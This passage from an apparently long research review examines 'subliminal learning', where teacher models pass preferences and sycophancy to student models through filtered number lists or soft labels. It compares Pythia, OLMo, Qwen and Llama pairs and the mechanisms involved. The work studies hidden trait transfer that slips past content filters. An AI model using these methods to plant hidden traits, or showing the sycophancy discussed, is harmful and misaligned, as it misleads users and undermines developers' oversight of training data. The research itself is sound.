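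The table's median gains with a shared data order (1.9) and without one (0.8) are not directly comparable, because the two rows contain different mixtures of animals. Preferences for dogs produce the largest gains, and they account for about half of the exceedances with a shared order but only a fifth without one. For dogs alone, the median gain is 3.3 with a shared order and 5.6 without. The preference for lions was not significant in the shared-order condition (p = 0.057).

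In OLMo, sharing the same random initialization gave no advantage. The share of students above every control was 37% when only the initialization was shared, 48% when only the corpus was shared, and 37% when neither was. The average gains in these three conditions did not differ significantly. Copies of one model were still ahead by an average of 8 to 9 points.

The results for the two families may differ because the Pythia models with a shared initialization were trained on the same text in a different order, while the OLMo models with a shared initialization were trained on different text. Training on different text might move the weights far enough to remove any advantage of the shared initialization. The OLMo experiments cannot test this explanation because they included no pair with the same initialization and the same text in a different order. They also covered only one animal and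 three to six pairs of models in each condition.

A teacher's effect on its own base model only weakly predicted its effect on other models. Tang and colleagues also gave lists from the 102 dog teachers in their steerability test to six other models with the same random initialization as Pythia-160M. The teachers' ranking by effect on Pythia-160M explained between 11% and 38% of the variation in their ranking by effect on each of the other models. Much of that explained variation came from how strongly the teachers themselves preferred dogs.

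With the lists held fixed, the student with the teacher's base model led the others throughout training in 70 of 72 comparisons between Pythia models and in all 15 between OLMo models. In the other two Pythia comparisons, a student with a different base model overtook it late in training.

### Could the controls explain the small gains?

The control students trained on lists that differed from the teachers' lists in length as well as in the preference. Fine-tuning on short sentences that end with an animal's name had also taught the teachers to stop early. The untuned Pythia-160M almost never stopped by itself, so its lists usually reached the limit of ten numbers, while the median dog teacher wrote about two numbers per list. The control students therefore trained on several times as many numbers as the dog teachers' students.

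Training on numbers can make a model less likely to name animals. In the pair with the six dog teachers, the control students' median probability of naming dogs was 0.4%, compared with 0.8% for the untrained model. A student trained on shorter lists might have lost less of its original tendency to name dogs, and so named them more often than the controls did without having learned anything about dogs.

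This could account for some of the smallest gains, but a student whose probabilities had only fallen less than the controls' should also be ahead of them on other animals. Tang and colleagues checked nine other animals in two cases where the gain for dogs was large enough to measure. The probability of naming dogs rose by 3 to 4 points over the control, while no other animal rose by more than 0.1. A smaller fall also cannot explain a gain of 10 or 60 points when the untrained model names the animal about 1% of the time. To determine whether it explains the smallest gains, researchers could use control teachers fine-tuned on sentences of the same form and length about something other than the target animal.

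Preferences for trees and colours also passed between separately pretrained models through number lists. The effect was significant in each condition when the researchers pooled the six preferences, but it failed for some individual preferences, such as pine between OLMo models with different initializations and corpora, and maple between Pythia and OLMo.

### Results for soft labels

Transfer between different models was much more consistent with soft labels. Tang and colleagues made a teacher prefer bears by fine-tuning it on about 8,000 short documents that mention in passing that bears are popular, such as one about a town's autumn festival where children like to carry bear-shaped lanterns. The student then wrote continuations of 20,000 openings taken from the Pile and trained on the teacher's probabilities for that text. A filter removed continuations that mentioned bears, other animals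 or related words. Control students had a placebo teacher.

The researchers first tested all 100 possible teacher-student pairings of ten versions of Pythia-160M, with bears and with lions as the target animal. Every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did, and students with the teacher's base model had no advantage over the rest.

They then tried 30 pairs of models that differed in size or family. Most paired two Pythia models, with between 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The others paired Pythia with AMD-OLMo-1B, or paired small models from two generations of Qwen. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of the 30 pairs, with an average gain of at least 2 points and a 95% confidence interval above zero. In all four failures, the student was Pythia-160M and the teacher had at least a billion weights.

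In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher from a different model had a stronger effect on the student than a teacher made from the student's own base model. The difference was about 30 points when AMD-OLMo-1B taught Pythia-410M or Pythia-1B. In five of the 13 pairs, the teacher from the different model had a weaker preference for bears than the teacher from the student's base model, so a stronger preference in the teacher might explain only some of the 13 results.

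However, soft labels can reveal the trait, because they include the teacher's raised probabilities for "bear" even when the text never mentions bears. After fine-tuning, words related to the target animal appeared among the teacher's ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. Any student that has "bear" in its vocabulary can learn from these probabilities, whatever its weights, which would explain why a shared base model made no difference.

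To measure how much this matters, the researchers removed 43 tokens from the loss, all spellings of the names of ten animals, including "bear". They also limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely remaining tokens. When teacher and student were both Pythia-160M, much less of the preference passed, though still more than in the controls. When Pythia-160M taught Pythia-410M, almost nothing passed. Before the removal, the same training had transmitted the preference in both directions between these two models.

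The effect that remained in the same-model pair may also come partly from hints, since the loss still included some words related to bears. The researchers tested the removal between different models only from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, so we do not know how much of the effect would remain in the other pairs.

The soft-label results therefore show that a developer who distils one model's probabilities into an unrelated model can pass on a preference that the training text never mentions. This is a practical concern because developers increasingly use this kind of distillation after pretraining. The number lists are better evidence on whether truly unrelated data can carry a trait between different models, because students trained on them never see a probability for an animal's name.

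### Tests with larger chat models

Feng and colleagues tested whether number lists could pass a trait between two widely used chat models from different companies. They gave a copy of Qwen2.5-7B a system prompt to love cats, collected a million number lists from it, and trained both Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on them. Llama named cats in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent afterwards. Under the same settings, the trained Qwen named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

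Each setting had only one run, although runs with 200,000 of the lists and two seeds per student showed the same gap. The comparison for Llama is with the untrained model rather than a control student, so the unfamiliar style of Qwen's numbers may explain some of the change. At some points in these experiments, a student stopped answering in words. The result agrees with the findings in smaller models, but a control student would make it much more convincing.

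Feng and colleagues report that Simon Schrodi and colleagues had already found some transfer through numbers between Gemma and Qwen models. Tang and colleagues describe these results as "a few modest cases" and note that Schrodi's group left a systematic study for later.

Blank and colleagues found no convincing transfer between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in both directions, using 10,000 lists and rank-8 LoRA adapters.

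| Preference | OLMo teacher: Qwen before and after | Qwen teacher: OLMo before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2.0% → 1.2% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Dogs | 10.1% → 5.2% | 11.9% → 13.2% |
| Tigers | 8.4% → 2.6% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

The largest rise was 1.3 points, and four of the six preferences became weaker. This is consistent with the Llama result. If a million lists move an unrelated student by only a few points, we should not expect a visible effect from a hundredth of the data.

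### How far the results reach

The Pythia students trained for up to 20 passes over their lists, and the length of training affects the comparison between pairs. In copies of the teacher's base model, the average gain peaked after 3 to 10 passes and then fell, while in students with a different base model it was still rising at the end. The largest gains between different Pythia models therefore often came from students that had also become worse at predicting ordinary text. The controls deteriorated similarly, so this damage alone does not produce the preference, but few developers would keep a model damaged this way.

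Tang and colleagues report that transfer between different Pythia models was statistically detectable after much shorter training. Training barely affected the OLMo models' ability to predict text, yet more than a third of students with a different base model still beat every control. The typical gain among those students, 2 to 3 points, is probably a better guide to what to expect in practice than the largest gains in Pythia.

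The experiments show that a preference can pass between models pretrained on different text collections. However, The Pile, Dolma, DCLM-baseline and C4 all include pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so every pair of models was trained on a good deal of similar English text, and perhaps many of the same pages. This leaves open whether a preference could pass between models whose training text had nothing in common.

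Pythia and OLMo also have similar tokenizers, so the transfer between them fits Brockers and colleagues' prediction about models that arrange their tokens in similar ways. Qwen, Llama and Gemma have tokenizers that differ more, so the weak effects between those models suggest that transfer does not strictly require similar tokenizers. No experiment has yet varied only the tokenizer.

Tang and colleagues also chose animals that the untrained models already tended to name, and "dog" was one of the two most likely animals in every Pythia model they used. Their students had to strengthen an existing tendency, which may be easier than acquiring a new ability from an unrelated teacher.

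Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on the skill of counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to do this and collected its answers to 11,000 ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with counting or spelling. In the best version of the experiment, training on such answers raised the accuracy of a fresh copy of Qwen from 27.3% to 59.8%. When the student was Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control student and 9.8% for the untrained model. The skill did not pass to Nemotron even though ordinary answers can contain far more hints than lists of numbers can. However, this was a single pair of models, and a larger dataset or different settings might change the outcome.

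## How does transfer vary between checkpoints and between directions?

Copies of one pretrained model pass preferences to each other far more easily than separately pretrained models do, but the closeness of their weights does not fully explain this. Tang and colleagues tested Pythia models saved at different points of pretraining and found that transfer did not always work well between a teacher and student made from the same checkpoint, even though they started from identical weights. Swapping the two roles also made a difference, although the distance between two sets of weights is the same in both directions.

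### Weak transfer at early checkpoints

Tang and colleagues took 15 checkpoints of Pythia-160M from between step 25,000 and the end of pretraining at step 143,000. They fine-tuned teachers from each checkpoint, then trained students from the same checkpoint on the teachers' number lists. They repeated this with the other versions of Pythia-160M. Preferences transferred only weakly at the early checkpoints, and transfer improved little until a sharp rise later in pretraining. The timing and size of the rise varied between models.

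The early teachers had learned their preference, since they named the right animal almost every time when completing sentence openings that they had not seen in fine-tuning. Either their lists did not yet transmit the preference well, or students from the same checkpoint could not learn it.

A lack of basic language ability is unlikely to be the reason. *PolyPythias* reports that the amount of information about grammar and meaning in the models' internal states had mostly levelled off by around step 10,000, long before the rise.

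The learning rate late in pretraining may matter. Tang and colleagues repeated Pythia-160M's pretraining a second time, with the same initial weights and data order but a newer version of the training program. They later found that the newer program keeps the learning rate higher through the second half of pretraining. Same-checkpoint transfer improved much less over this run. However, this result comes from a single model, and its students' gain peaked early, then fell to 11% of that peak. The difference might have been smaller if the researchers had stopped training the students sooner.

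### Pairing every teacher with every student

To separate the teacher's contribution from the student's, Tang and colleagues took 13 checkpoints from step 75,000 onwards and trained students from each checkpoint on lists from teachers from every checkpoint. They averaged the results for each of the 169 combinations over five ways of fine-tuning the teacher and three random seeds for the student.

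Transfer was weak when both checkpoints came from before the sharp rise. When either the teacher or the student came from a late checkpoint, transfer generally grew as the other's checkpoint got later. Strong transfer therefore needs a teacher whose lists transmit the preference and a student that responds to them, and both abilities develop during pretraining.

A checkpoint's effect as a teacher and its responsiveness as a student do not develop at the same rate. Teachers from step 85,000 of Pythia-160M had a larger effect on students from later checkpoints than on students from step 85,000, which responded weakly to teachers from any checkpoint. In this case, students that did not share the teacher's starting weights learned more from the lists than students that did.

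### Teacher and student factors

Tang and colleagues summarise each grid with a formula:

M(t, s) ≈ a(t) · b(s) + c · exp(−|t − s| / L)

M(t, s) is the gain over the control when a teacher from checkpoint t trains a student from checkpoint s. The teacher factor a(t) measures how well checkpoint t transmits the preference, and the student factor b(s) measures how well checkpoint s acquires it. The last term corrects for closeness. It is largest when the two checkpoints are the same and shrinks with more pretraining steps between them.

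The table below is an invented example with one early and one late checkpoint. Closeness adds 4 percentage points when the teacher and student come from the same checkpoint and 1 point when they come from different ones.

| Invented gains, in percentage points | Early student (factor 1) | Late student (factor 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Early teacher (factor 6) | 6 × 1 + 4 = 10 | 6 × 5 + 1 = 31 |
| Late teacher (factor 8) | 8 × 1 + 1 = 9 | 8 × 5 + 4 = 44 |

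The early checkpoint's lists produce a gain of 31 points in the late student but only 10 points in the early student. Someone who tested the lists only on the early student might wrongly conclude that they hardly transmit the preference.

Transfer between the two checkpoints is also unequal, at 31 points from early to late and 9 points from late to early. The closeness term is the same in both directions, so it cancels, and the difference is a(t)b(s) − a(s)b(t), or 30 − 8 = 22 points. Transfer is stronger when the teacher is the checkpoint with the higher ratio of teacher factor to student factor. This ratio is 6 for the early checkpoint and 1.6 for the late one, so transfer is stronger from early to late even though the late checkpoint has the higher teacher factor.

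The formula explains 95% to 98% of the variation in thirteen Pythia grids. When Tang and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the cells, it explained 90% to 97% of the variation in the rest. The product alone, without the closeness term, explains 85% to 97% of the variation in the full grids, so closeness adds 1 to 10 percentage points within one pretraining run.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because transfer generally rises with both checkpoints and many formulas that do the same would fit fairly well. Adding the two factors instead of multiplying them explains 67% to 83%. A formula that uses only the earlier of the two checkpoints explains 73% to 93%, nearly as much as the plain product in some models. But that formula predicts equal transfer in both directions, so it cannot reproduce results like those for step 85,000.

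The full formula also worked well in three of four OLMo pretraining runs, explaining 94% to 95% of the variation in cells left out of the fit. In the fourth run, it explained 70%, while the plain product explained only 32%. Transfer between some pairs of checkpoints in that run was evidently stronger or weaker than their separate abilities would suggest.

The student factors, which measure each checkpoint's responsiveness as a student, are more stable than the teacher factors. Tang and colleagues took the student factors from one set of teachers, applied them to teachers fine-tuned with different settings, and refitted only the teacher factors. This explained 85% to 96% of the variation, almost as much as refitting both. When they kept both sets of factors and adjusted only the overall scale, the figure fell to between 67% and 91%. How well a checkpoint teaches therefore depends partly on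 how it got the trait.

### Soft labels: transmitting comes before acquiring

With soft labels, transfer appeared much earlier in pretraining. Tang and colleagues distilled a preference for bears at nine checkpoints, the first at step 1,000. Same-checkpoint transfer was close to zero at that step. By step 4,000 it was present whether or not the models shared a random start or training text, and it did not rise sharply later.

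They also crossed early and late checkpoints in 33 grids, most of them between two different models. In every grid, teachers from step 2,000 passed the preference for bears to students from step 8,000 and later. In the opposite direction, the late teachers had almost no effect on students from step 2,000, although their own preference was stronger. In the three grids that went back to step 1,000, teachers from that step transmitted almost nothing. The ability to transmit the preference therefore appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the ability to acquire it between steps 2,000 and 4,000.

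The first of these dates may reflect only when the teachers could learn the preference. These teachers' own preference grew stronger at later checkpoints over the same range of steps, unlike that of the teachers in the number-list experiments. The evidence from step 1,000 is also limited, because all three grids used Pythia-160M as the student.

The students' delay is harder to explain away, since the late teachers clearly had the preference and soft labels include the probability of "bear" directly. The text may have been too poor, because the student writes it and a model at step 2,000 may rarely produce anything that a teacher might continue with an animal. Tang and colleagues did not test this. They also caution against attributing the earlier onset to soft labels alone, because the teachers' fine-tuning and the students' data differed as well.

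### Swapping teacher and student

Transfer between separately pretrained models also differs by direction. For each pair of Pythia models, Tang and colleagues compared the average gains in the two directions, using the same training settings for both.

The second repeat of Pythia-160M passed a preference for dogs strongly to the original Pythia-160M and to the first repeat, but acquired little from either. All three models share the same random initialization and data order, so those factors cannot explain why transfer was stronger in one direction. The second repeat was also the teacher's base in the two comparisons where a student with a different base model eventually overtook the student with the same one. Students built from the second repeat lose much of what they gain from a teacher with the same base.

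The OLMo models differ in a similar way. Of the three, each trained on a different text collection, the C4 model ranked last in transfer to copies of itself. As a teacher of models trained on the other collections, however, it did better than the Dolma model and at least as well as the DCLM model.

Tang and colleagues compared four Pythia models on all four animals, and which models were strong teachers or strong students differed for each animal. The imbalances were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs. The stronger direction usually stayed the same throughout the students' training, but for transfer between the two repeats of Pythia-160M, it reversed partway through.

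Model size also does not reliably predict which direction of transfer is stronger. With number lists, the average gain between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M was about the same in both directions. Relative to how often the untrained student named dogs, transfer from the larger model to the smaller was somewhat stronger (p = 0.043). With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed the preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to a copy of itself, but it acquired little of the preference from any of them.

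Pythia-160M seems to be unusually unresponsive as a student to soft labels from larger models, even though it responds to Pythia-410M's number lists. A general limit on how much a small student can absorb from a larger teacher does not explain this well, because Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B passed the preference about equally in both directions, and their size ratio is about the same as that between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M.

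### Five seeds of Pythia-410M

A smaller study, posted on LessWrong in 2026, tested whether a trait transfers better when the teacher and student share a seed. It used five Pythia-410M models that differed in their random initialization and the order of their training text. The researcher used a steering vector to give each teacher a leaning towards entertainment.

The researcher in this study took 10,000 ordinary questions, each with two existing answers that the teachers had not written, and marked as preferred whichever answer the steering vector made more probable relative to the unsteered teacher. The students were then trained by direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Most of the pairs looked like normal training data, such as two similar explanations of why grass cannot grow on the moon. After training, one of the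 most affected students continued neutral news openings by writing about films, actors and television episodes.

The researcher arranged the results in a five-by-five confusion matrix, with a row for each teacher's seed and a column for each student's. If sharing a seed helped, the diagonal cells, where teacher and student have the same seed, would stand out. The diagonal did stand out in a companion experiment that compared three topics instead of five seeds, so the method can detect such a pattern. The seed experiment showed no consistent diagonal. Transfer was concentrated in seeds 3 and 4, both within each seed and between the two, and data from seed 3's teacher had the largest effect on students overall. The post suggests that these two seeds, unlike the others, have a capacity for teaching and learning the trait.

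This looks like the teacher and student factors in Tang and colleagues' grids, but the post does not mention another possible explanation. In *PolyPythias*, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model are the only two outliers among fifty pretraining runs. Both had spikes in training loss and drops in accuracy. They may have responded alike because their pretraining went wrong in similar ways, and models damaged like this may be easier to push towards a topic.

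The study is also hard to compare with the number experiments. It tested the seeds with only one trait, and whole answers can contain hints about entertainment that numbers cannot. It measured change from the untrained model, so preference training itself could explain some of the effect. Its results don't support a same-seed advantage, but they are only weak evidence against one.

### Where relatedness still matters

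Differences in teaching and learning ability explain most of the variation in transfer within one pretraining run, but not between separately pretrained models. Tang and colleagues tested the transfer of a preference for cats using four Pythia models. Among students that beat every control, the median gain was 23 points when the teacher was a copy of the same model and 0.9 points when it was one of the other three. Each of the four can teach and learn, so a lack of either ability cannot explain the weak transfer between them.

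*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a different kind of training. Small Llama and Qwen students wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, a judge model that preferred a particular animal scored them, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. When the judge was a copy of the student's own base model, the student's preference shifted slightly but detectably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 experiments.

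Kim and Choi then used judges from the other model family. The preference still affected these judges' scores in 45 of the 46 experiments, but it raised the scores of different lists. Its effects on the new judge's scores and on those of the student's own judge had a correlation of at most 0.12, and no experiment showed detectable transfer. The students could respond to a signal, and the new judges' scores could carry one, but it was mostly in lists that did not change these students' preferences. Number lists from an unrelated teacher may fail to transmit a trait for a similar reason, but a judge's scores differ enough from a teacher's text that this needs its own test.

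Partial transfer between two related checkpoints, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 may be, is therefore ambiguous. The first may be a poor teacher, the second may be a poor student, or the two may have drifted apart. To tell these apart, researchers need to test each checkpoint with itself and with the other in both directions. Call the checkpoints A and B and write A→B for the gain when A is the teacher. If only the teacher and student factors matter, they cancel in the ratio

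(A→B × B→A) / (A→A × B→B)

which then equals 1. A ratio below 1 means that the checkpoints do worse with each other than their separate abilities predict. In the invented example, the ratio is 31 × 9 / (10 × 44), or about 0.63, and without the closeness term it would be exactly 1. The ratio is unreliable when either checkpoint has almost no effect on itself, as happens early in pretraining, because a small measurement error can then change it a great deal.

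## What in the data is specific to one model?

Number lists transmit a preference well between copies of one model but only weakly between separately pretrained models. Most of what the student learns from must therefore be specific to the model that wrote the lists. The most plausible explanation is that a preference slightly changes the probability of many numbers, and these changes differ between models but overlap a little.

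### The system prompt as a steering vector

Blank and colleagues argue that the system prompt affects the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector. The teacher's vector, which they also used to measure steerability, is the average shift that the prompt causes in a model's activations. The student's vector is the average change in its activations after fine-tuning, measured with a neutral prompt both times. The cosine between the two vectors rose steadily during training, but it stayed at about 0.1 in students trained on ordinary number lists.

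The two vectors could be aligned without causing the preference, so the researchers tested whether each was necessary and sufficient. When they removed the teacher's vector from a prompted teacher's activations while it wrote its lists, students acquired almost none of the preference. Students did acquire it when the researchers added the vector to an unprompted teacher. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it name the animal much more often. Resetting the trained student's activations along that direction to their original values removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

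Students learned the teacher's vector even when it had no meaning. When teachers were steered in random directions, the activations of students trained on their lists shifted in the same directions, although the students showed no visible trait. In this account, a vector for loving cats affects a model's writing in two ways. Some effects follow from the vector's meaning, such as more mentions of cats, and the filter removes those. Others happen to result from the model's particular weights, such as a slightly higher probability of 417, and these remain in the lists.

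A student recovers the teacher's vector imperfectly. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the recovery as a noisy inverse problem, in which a single training step gives a distorted version of the vector. Correcting for the model's unequal sensitivity to different directions substantially reduces the distortion.

### Why the same lists affect another model differently

Suppose that a preference for cats makes a teacher model write 417 more often and 602 less often in its lists of numbers. A copy of the teacher can learn to predict those lists by strengthening its own preference for cats. In a different model, the same preference might make 417 less likely and 602 more likely. Training that model on the same lists would then weaken its preference for cats.

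For small changes, a short calculation gives the strength of this push at each position in a list, compared with a control student:

push ≈ Cov(δ_T, δ_S)

Here δ_T(n) is how much the preference changes the teacher's log-probability for number n, and δ_S(n) is how much the same preference would change the student's. The covariance weights each number by how often the teacher writes it without the trait. If 417 and 602 are equally common and the preference changes their log-probabilities by +0.2 and −0.2 in the teacher, the push on a copy of the teacher is 0.04. If the preference would change them by −0.1 and +0.1 in another student, the push on that student is −0.02.

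When teacher and student are the same model, the covariance is a variance, so it cannot be negative. The variance has the same squared form as in the theorem about shared starting weights. For two different models, the covariance can have either sign. If it is usually slightly positive, we would expect the pattern found in Pythia and OLMo, where most students of an unrelated teacher gained little but a minority showed clear gains.

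Blank and colleagues ran a related test on Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They extracted a vector from each model for each of four animals and six emotions, and added it to that model's activations. They then measured whether this helped the model predict text that either model had written with the trait. Each model's vectors reliably reduced its loss on its own numbers, but OLMo's vectors increased OLMo's loss on Qwen's numbers.

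The test was repeated with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which share a base model. The vectors reduced the loss in every combination. On ordinary prose written with the trait, steering the Instruct model reduced its loss by 61.3% on its own text and by 57.3% on the Think model's text. The cross-model reductions were smaller for number lists, but still positive.

This fits the idea that a vector's accidental effects are specific to a base model, but the test measures only how well a steered model predicts existing text. The researchers did not train a student for this test, though they did train Qwen and OLMo students in a separate small experiment.

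The loss test also lacks a control. Steering can make a model worse at predicting any unfamiliar numbers, so the researchers would need to measure the change in loss on lists that Qwen wrote without the trait. It is also puzzling that OLMo's vectors did not help it predict prose in which Qwen openly expressed the trait, since the effects of a vector's meaning should be much the same in both models.

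Tang and colleagues compared the effects of steering with those of training. They added the vectors of their 102 dog-preferring Pythia-160M teachers to the six other models that had trained on those teachers' lists. The more a teacher's vector raised a model's preference for dogs, the more that model tended to learn from the teacher's lists, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.61. However, once they accounted for the strength of the teacher's own preference, no consistent relationship remained.

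### How much do number frequencies carry?

A preference could change how often the teacher writes each number, or how each number depends on the ones before it. To isolate the first effect, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a teacher's 10,000 lists. They then took lists written by the untuned model and replaced every number with an independent draw from those frequencies. The resulting lists had no meaningful order and no connection to their prompts.

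Students with the teacher's base model still acquired part of the preference from the synthetic lists. Across four animals and three versions of Pythia-160M, these lists produced 40% to 92% as much transfer as the real lists. For a preference for elephants in four OLMo models, they produced 5% to 36% as much. Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers randomly reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

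In earlier experiments, Cloud's and Schrodi's groups had instead concluded that the signal was in the sequences, not in particular numbers. Tang and colleagues report that both groups shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept every number but destroyed the order. Transfer then fell sharply in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma.

List length may explain part of the disagreement. The Pythia teachers in the main comparison wrote only 1.0 to 1.2 numbers per list on average, so their lists had almost no order to lose. Twelve other teachers, made from the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M, wrote longer lists, and their synthetic lists retained only 11% of the transfer, which is much closer to the earlier findings. Length does not fully explain the disagreement, because the strong OLMo teachers also wrote mostly single numbers and their synthetic lists still retained little of the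 transfer.

The short lists also make the 40% to 92% range an overestimate. The synthetic lists contained about ten numbers each, so they gave a student roughly ten draws from the teacher's frequencies for every one in the real lists. The table shows how much transfer of the preference for dogs remained in Pythia-160M with ten numbers per synthetic list and with one.

| Checkpoint | About ten sampled numbers per list | One sampled number per list |
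|---|---|---|
| Step 115,000 | 111% | 61% |
| Step 125,000 | 101% | 63% |
| Step 143,000 (final) | 62% | 29% |

The comparison with one number is fairer. It suggests that frequencies account for roughly 30% to 60% of the transfer at these checkpoints.

The share retained depended mainly on the teacher's checkpoint. It ranged from 28% to 129% across teacher checkpoints when averaged over students, but stayed between 76% and 92% for students from step 95,000 onwards when averaged over teachers. Whether a preference is mostly in the frequencies or in the sequences therefore seems to depend more on the teacher than on the student. Each student came from the same pretraining run as its teacher, so we do not know which part of the signal passes better between separately pretrained models.

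### Changing a preference without a teacher

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that the numbers that favour an animal differ between models. Without this difference, number frequencies could not be specific to one model, because any language model can learn that 417 is common in a set of lists.

They used lists of uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999, with no teacher, and first trained Llama-3.2-1B on all of them. Using the gradients of this trained model, they estimated how much each number pushed it towards naming a chosen animal instead of other animals. They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the same lists but left some of the numbers out of the loss, so those numbers stayed in the text but the model did not train to predict them.

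Leaving out the 27% of numbers that pushed most strongly against elephants raised the share of answers naming elephants from 17% to 80%. Leaving out those that pushed most strongly towards elephants reduced it to about zero, while leaving out a random 27% had almost no effect. The same method raised the share for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but barely changed it for polar bears.

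The effect came from many numbers, not a few special ones. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated push toward elephants and left out one tenth of the ranking at a time. The share naming elephants rose steadily, from 1% without the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% without the most anti-elephant tenth. This agrees with the covariance formula, in which every number contributes a little.

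The most effective numbers differed between models, even those trained by the same recipe with different seeds or data orders. Fine-tuning may also matter. The original Llama and the copy trained on random numbers differed by a single training pass over the lists. When the researchers ranked the numbers with the original instead of the copy, leaving out the anti-elephant numbers raised the elephant share only to between 25% and 28%.

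The numbers in these lists are random, but the researchers used the model's own answers about animals to choose which ones to omit, so the choice contains information about elephants. The work is preliminary, and Long and Paulo are unsure why the method works. Researchers could still use it to test the account above by ranking the numbers for one animal in two models, measuring how well the rankings agree, and checking whether better agreement predicts more transfer between the models.

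### Links that separately trained models share

Some of the links that can transmit a preference are much the same in separately pretrained models. Madl fine-tuned a teacher model, Pythia-410M, to give a higher probability to one word, such as "seven". Madl then trained student models to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, leaving "seven" out of the loss. The students' probability of "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

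The preference passed through related words such as "eight" and "nine", which are entangled with "seven" in the output head. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives these words more probability, and training a student to raise their probability raises its probability of "seven" too. When Madl also left the 100 tokens most similar to "seven" out of the loss, the student's probability of "seven" fell from 0.49 to 0.03. Leaving out 100 equally common but unrelated tokens had no effect.

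Separately trained models arrange related words in similar ways. Madl compared Pythia-410M with a version trained on text with duplicates removed. For each of a set of tokens, Madl listed the 40 most similar tokens in each model. On average, 66% of the tokens that appeared on at least one list appeared on both. In all eight comparisons, students made from the version trained without duplicates acquired the teacher's preference at least as strongly as students made from the teacher's own base model.

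This pair may not be a clean test of the random start, because Madl says in one place that the second model has a new seed and in another that it has the same seed. RedPajama-INCITE-3B, a larger model, is better evidence because it comes from a separate pretraining run and shares only the tokenizer with Pythia. Students built on it reached an average probability of 0.58 for the hidden word, compared with 0.53 for a student built on the teacher's base model.

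However, the teacher's probabilities for "eight" and "nine" are a strong hint about "seven". The soft-label experiments with bears also gave students hints about the preference. Number lists contain no such hints about animals. For example, "eagle", a close neighbour of "owl", never appears in them.

Madl found the same mechanism in number lists when the preference was for a digit, whose neighbours are mostly other numbers. The effect was much smaller, with the average probability rising from about 0.00015 before training to 0.017 after. Madl does not claim that this is the main way preferences pass through number lists.

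### Behaviour that depends on the rest of the network

Related words do not explain every kind of transfer. Madl also studied sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's claim whether or not it is true. Madl measured it as the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones, so that a general tendency to say yes would cancel out. The students trained on a sycophantic teacher's probabilities in reply to factual claims, and the loss excluded words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong".

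In Gemma-3-1B, the students acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Also excluding words similar to those already excluded reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step had almost eliminated the preference for "seven". Madl then swapped parts between a trained student and the original model. The student's body (everything except the output head) kept the behaviour when combined with the original head, while the student's head showed almost none of it when combined with the original body.

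Madl classifies this kind of transfer as partly dependent on the initialization, but the evidence is indirect. The student's first update was slightly aligned with the teacher's change in weights (a cosine of about 0.06). Madl reports no sycophancy experiment in which the teacher and student had different base models. The prompts also contained the kind of claim that triggers the behaviour, so this was not transfer through unrelated data.

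Madl's test with 16 random output heads is more direct evidence that how much a shared base model matters depends on the route of transmission. Students trained through those heads acquired a slightly stronger word preference if they shared the teacher's base model. Students trained through the ordinary vocabulary acquired the preference from the same teacher with either base model, at probabilities of 0.53 and 0.63.

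The students with a different base model also learned to match the random heads. Training reduced their loss by 87%, compared with 97% for the students with the teacher's base model, so a failure to learn the training task probably does not explain most of the difference in preference. However, so little of the preference passed through the random heads that the experiment is weak evidence of how large the advantage of a shared base model usually is.

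### Do these explanations compete?

The proposed explanations mostly describe different parts of one process. A steering vector describes what changes inside the student, number frequencies are one part of the data that can cause the change, and the output vocabulary affects how the change appears in the model's answers. In the single-word experiments, Madl found that one direction in the student's internal state explained 99.5% of the variation in how much each token's score rose. Madl therefore regards the steering and vocabulary explanations as two views of the same mechanism.

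Studies disagree about teachers with system prompts. Hadley and Gultepe report that students of steered teachers imitate steering vectors but students of prompted teachers do not, whereas Blank and colleagues found closely aligned vectors with prompted teachers. The two groups used different models and may have measured imitation differently. A prompt also does more than add one vector. When Blank and colleagues added the cat vector just before the model's reply, it improved prediction of the teacher's numbers by only 32% as much as the full cat prompt did.

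The covariance formula could also explain why transfer strengthened when teacher and student had the same noise in their weights. It predicts an increase if the noise made the model's numbers depend more strongly on the prompt. The size of the increase is uncertain. Hadley and Gultepe's ICML 2026 abstract gave factors of 2.7 for Gemma and 1.8 for Llama, well above those in their fuller version from August.

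Later experiments found that subliminal learning sometimes transfers between models, so Blank and colleagues go too far when they say that model-specific effects explain why it does not. Their account can allow for weak transfer if the accidental effects of a preference overlap slightly between models. The overlap should be much larger for related words such as "seven" and "eight", which appear in similar contexts in almost any English text. Apart from a few cultural associations, nothing comparable in ordinary text would lead separately trained models to associate the same numbers with cats.

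## Does transfer across families through ordinary text count against the condition?

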